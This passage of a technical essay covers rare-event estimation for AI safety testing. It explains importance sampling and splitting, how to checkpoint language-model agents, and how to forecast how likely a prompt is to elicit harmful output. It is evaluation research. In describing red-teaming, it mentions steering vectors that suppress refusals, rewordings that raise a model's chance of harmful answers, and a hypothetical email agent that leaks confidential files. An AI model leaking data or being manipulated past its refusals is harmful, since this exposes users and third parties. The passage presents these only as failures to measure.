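p̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ × P(run i)/Q(run i),

where fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities in the original and altered systems. The estimate is right on average, provided that the altered system can produce every failing run that the original can.

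In the mining race, the tester can swap the two sides' shares, so that the attacker has 90% of the hash rate and always catches up. Each attacker block multiplies the run's weight by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each honest block multiplies it by 9. When the attacker draws level from six behind, there are six more attacker blocks than honest ones, so the weight is always (1/9)⁶ = 1/531,441, and a single run gives the exact probability.

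A slightly different choice works much worse. If the altered attacker has 97% of the hash rate, each additional pair of blocks, one from each side, roughly triples the weight. Long races are then rare, but their weights are so large that the variance of the estimate is infinite.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show where the variance comes from:

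variance = (p²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of altered runs that fail, and D is the variance of the failing runs' weights divided by the square of their mean. Making failures more common reduces the first term. The second term grows if the altered system produces some kinds of failure much more readily than others.

Suppose the email agent leaks in ten runs per million. In one of the ten it attaches a confidential file, and in the other nine it pastes the text into a message. A tester alters the agent so that it attaches the file in half of all runs but pastes the text in only one run in 100 million. In 1,000 altered runs, about 500 leak, each with a weight of 2 in a million, so the estimate is about one in a million. The apparent margin of error is only 6%, but the true rate is ten times the estimate. A single pasted leak would have a weight of 900 and would raise the estimate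 to about 90%. These rare leaks make the variance about 810 times that of plain sampling, but the tester will almost certainly never see one, so the results will look accurate.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, limit the weights by mixing in ordinary runs. If a tenth of all runs come from the original agent, no weight can exceed 10, and the variance is at most ten times that of plain sampling. But this doesn't reveal the missing leaks, because a sample of 1,000 runs would contain only about 100 ordinary ones, with less than a 0.1% chance that any of them contains a pasted leak. To rule out any unknown kind of failure that occurs in one in a million runs, the tester would again need about 3 million ordinary runs. Importance sampling therefore saves runs only if the tester has another reason to believe that the altered system covers all the important kinds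 of failure.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the system's probabilities alone and breaks the path to failure into stages. The tester chooses stages that every failing run must pass through, and starts many runs from the beginning. Whenever a run reaches the first stage, the tester saves its state. The next batch of runs starts from the saved states and tries to reach the second stage, and so on. With three stages, where the third is the failure itself, the probability is

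p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2).

For the attacker who starts six blocks behind, the stages could be four behind, two behind and level. The exact probability of each step is 1/81. Suppose the tester makes 10,000 runs per stage, and 120, 131 and 118 of them succeed. The estimate is

0.0120 × 0.0131 × 0.0118 ≈ 1.85 in a million,

while the exact value is 1.88. These 30,000 short runs give a standard error of about 15%. Plain sampling would need about 22 million.

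According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), the method's efficiency depends strongly on the levels at which runs split. In the mining example, using six stages of one block each, with 5,000 runs per stage, would reduce the standard error from 15% to 10% for the same total number of runs.

The mining race is an easy case because only the attacker's distance from the public chain matters. In most systems, runs that reach the same stage are in different states, and some are much closer to failure than others. If only a few runs reach a stage, all later runs descend from those few, so their results are correlated and the standard error is larger than the simple calculation gives.

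### What a language-model agent has to provide

For importance sampling, the tester can alter the agent's model and needs the probability that each version, original and altered, assigns to every token the agent wrote. Each run is weighted by the ratio of these two probabilities, multiplied over all the tokens. The mailbox and the other tools follow the same rules in both cases, so their probabilities cancel. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give a formula of this kind for conversations with several turns in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, but have not tested it. Long runs are a serious obstacle because small differences multiply. If the two versions' probabilities differ by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens.

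Splitting doesn't need token probabilities, but the tester must be able to copy a run midway. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) specifies a checkpoint that holds all the simulator state needed for a restart. For the email agent, that state includes anything it has changed outside the mailbox. The tester can copy it in a sandbox, but not on a real web service. Williams and colleagues had a similar problem when they replayed coding sessions with hundreds of tool calls, so they used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, another model misidentified the imitation as the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

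The copies must also be able to diverge. At temperature zero, with tools that always respond the same way, every copy would repeat the same run.

Finally, splitting needs a score for how close a run is to failure. For a leak by attachment, the stages could be opening a confidential file, starting a message to an outsider and sending it with the file attached. If each step had a 1% chance, 10,000 runs per stage would estimate the one-in-a-million risk with a standard error of about 17%. At $5 to $15 per run, that would cost at most $150,000 to $450,000, compared with $170 million to $500 million for plain sampling. But these stages would miss an agent that pasted the text into the message instead. The ideal score, as Yang and colleagues point out, is the probability that the run will eventually fail, but at the start of a run that is the number the tester wants to estimate.

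Neither method corrects a judge's mistakes, and false alarms would swamp failures this rare.

### From image classifiers to language models

In 2018 Stefan Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers. They changed an image's pixels at random within a small range and estimated the chance that the network would give the wrong label. A classifier suits the method because it has a natural score, the gap between its output for the right label and its highest output for a wrong one.

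Text is harder to search because a tester can't change a word by a tiny amount. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for inputs that would make a small language model give a particular next token the highest probability. Importance sampling fails if the search finds no such input, because the estimate is then zero, so they also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations. One method splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand observed activations yield a million artificial ones.

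This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the method only removes correlation, which doesn't guarantee independence. They found that it tends to overestimate rare probabilities. They also criticise an adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before comparing estimates, because it requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. Their alternative applies splitting to the activations. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better than the older method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

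In 2026 Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained a copy of a language model to produce a chosen word more often and used it for importance sampling. For words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ in texts by the small model GPT-2, 128 samples were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of 15 of the true value. Training each copy took another 38,400 samples. Even counting these, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. When the event was three words appearing in any order, the largest gain in efficiency was 11-fold, although those events were also less rare.

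Yang and colleagues could check these estimates because the model assigns a probability to the chosen word at every step. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears gives a precise reference value, even if the word almost never appears. No such calculation exists for "the agent leaks a file", so a tester would have nothing to check the estimate against.

Angell and colleagues studied more realistic failures, in which a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests. They added a vector to the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, then reweighted the samples to correct for the change. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights.

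They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the risk. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully with probability 5 × 10⁻¹². For one rewording, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³. The second figure is plausible, but the first is far too low to check with their reference runs of 10,000 samples per request. Even if none of those samples is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer is 3 × 10⁻⁴. An estimate as low as 10⁻¹² could also mean that the altered model missed the most likely harmful answers.

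Kim and colleagues varied the inputs, using mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures were heavily concentrated in certain inputs. In one problem, gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its mistakes when one of the fractions was 2/7. Sampling such cases more often reduced the number of model calls by a factor of up to 156. They could do this because they had a complete list of possible inputs, which nobody has for an email agent.

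For closed commercial models, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split on the prompts instead of the runs. They measured how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens in response to artificial prompts of 40 tokens. In one test of an Nvidia model, they took the 10% of prompts with the longest answers, which had at least 637 tokens, and made small random changes to find more prompts that passed this level. The top 10% of the new set had answers of at least 1,267 tokens. After another round, 93% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

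0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.0093.

This took 2,800 model calls. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about 26 such answers, enough for a standard error of 20%, so splitting gained little here. It helped more with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. Eshra and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.0335% from 3,700 calls, in which plain sampling would have found about one case. They claim accuracy only in the range where they checked the results against plain sampling. They also warn that the figures don't estimate rates in real use, since generating the prompts differently changed some of them by up to a factor of 100.

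### Forecasting from small samples

A tester can also measure common risks and extrapolate to rare ones. A prompt that seems harmless may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call its elicitation probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they tried to predict the highest elicitation probability among many thousands of prompts by testing a few hundred.

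Researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that a Claude model would write one particular harmful sentence. The calculation takes a single pass through the model, so they could measure tiny probabilities without sampling. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

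Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−b),

with constants C and b. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest probabilities in the small set. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁶. Then b is 0.1, and the forecast for one in 100,000 is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Ten points don't determine b very precisely. If it were 0.07 or 0.13, the forecast from the same one-in-1,000 value would be 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ or 5 × 10⁻⁴.

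The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

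In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords instead of using one fixed sentence. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The extrapolation works only if the line stays straight beyond the data, but it can bend in either direction. The formula implies that Q(n) approaches 1 as n grows, so with enough prompts, one of them will almost always succeed. If a separate filter blocks the harmful answer regardless of the prompt, the true curve levels off and the forecast is too high.

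The more dangerous case is a rare kind of prompt that works much better than the rest. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses a trick that nearly always succeeds. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt, and its ten highest values may lie on a perfect line. But 90,000 prompts in real use have a 99% chance of containing at least one. As with unseen transitions in a Markov decision process, no analysis of the 1,000 prompts can rule out such a trick.

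A tester can tell that the line is unreliable if the ten highest points already curve, or if forecasts from two halves of the test set disagree. The best check is to forecast a larger set from a smaller one and then run the larger set, as Jones and colleagues did. All their forecasts were for sets they could run, at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. A forecast for a billion prompts can't be checked this way. Jones and colleagues also drew both sets from the same source, while a real attacker can change tactics after each failure.

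Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with estimates of how often a model gives any harmful answer, and reported accurate forecasts for unseen requests. But they reworded each of 309 requests 25 times and split the rewordings at random, 30% for fitting and 70% for testing, so nearly every request in the test set also appeared in the fitting data with different wording. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but a kind of request not among the 309 could still have a much higher risk.
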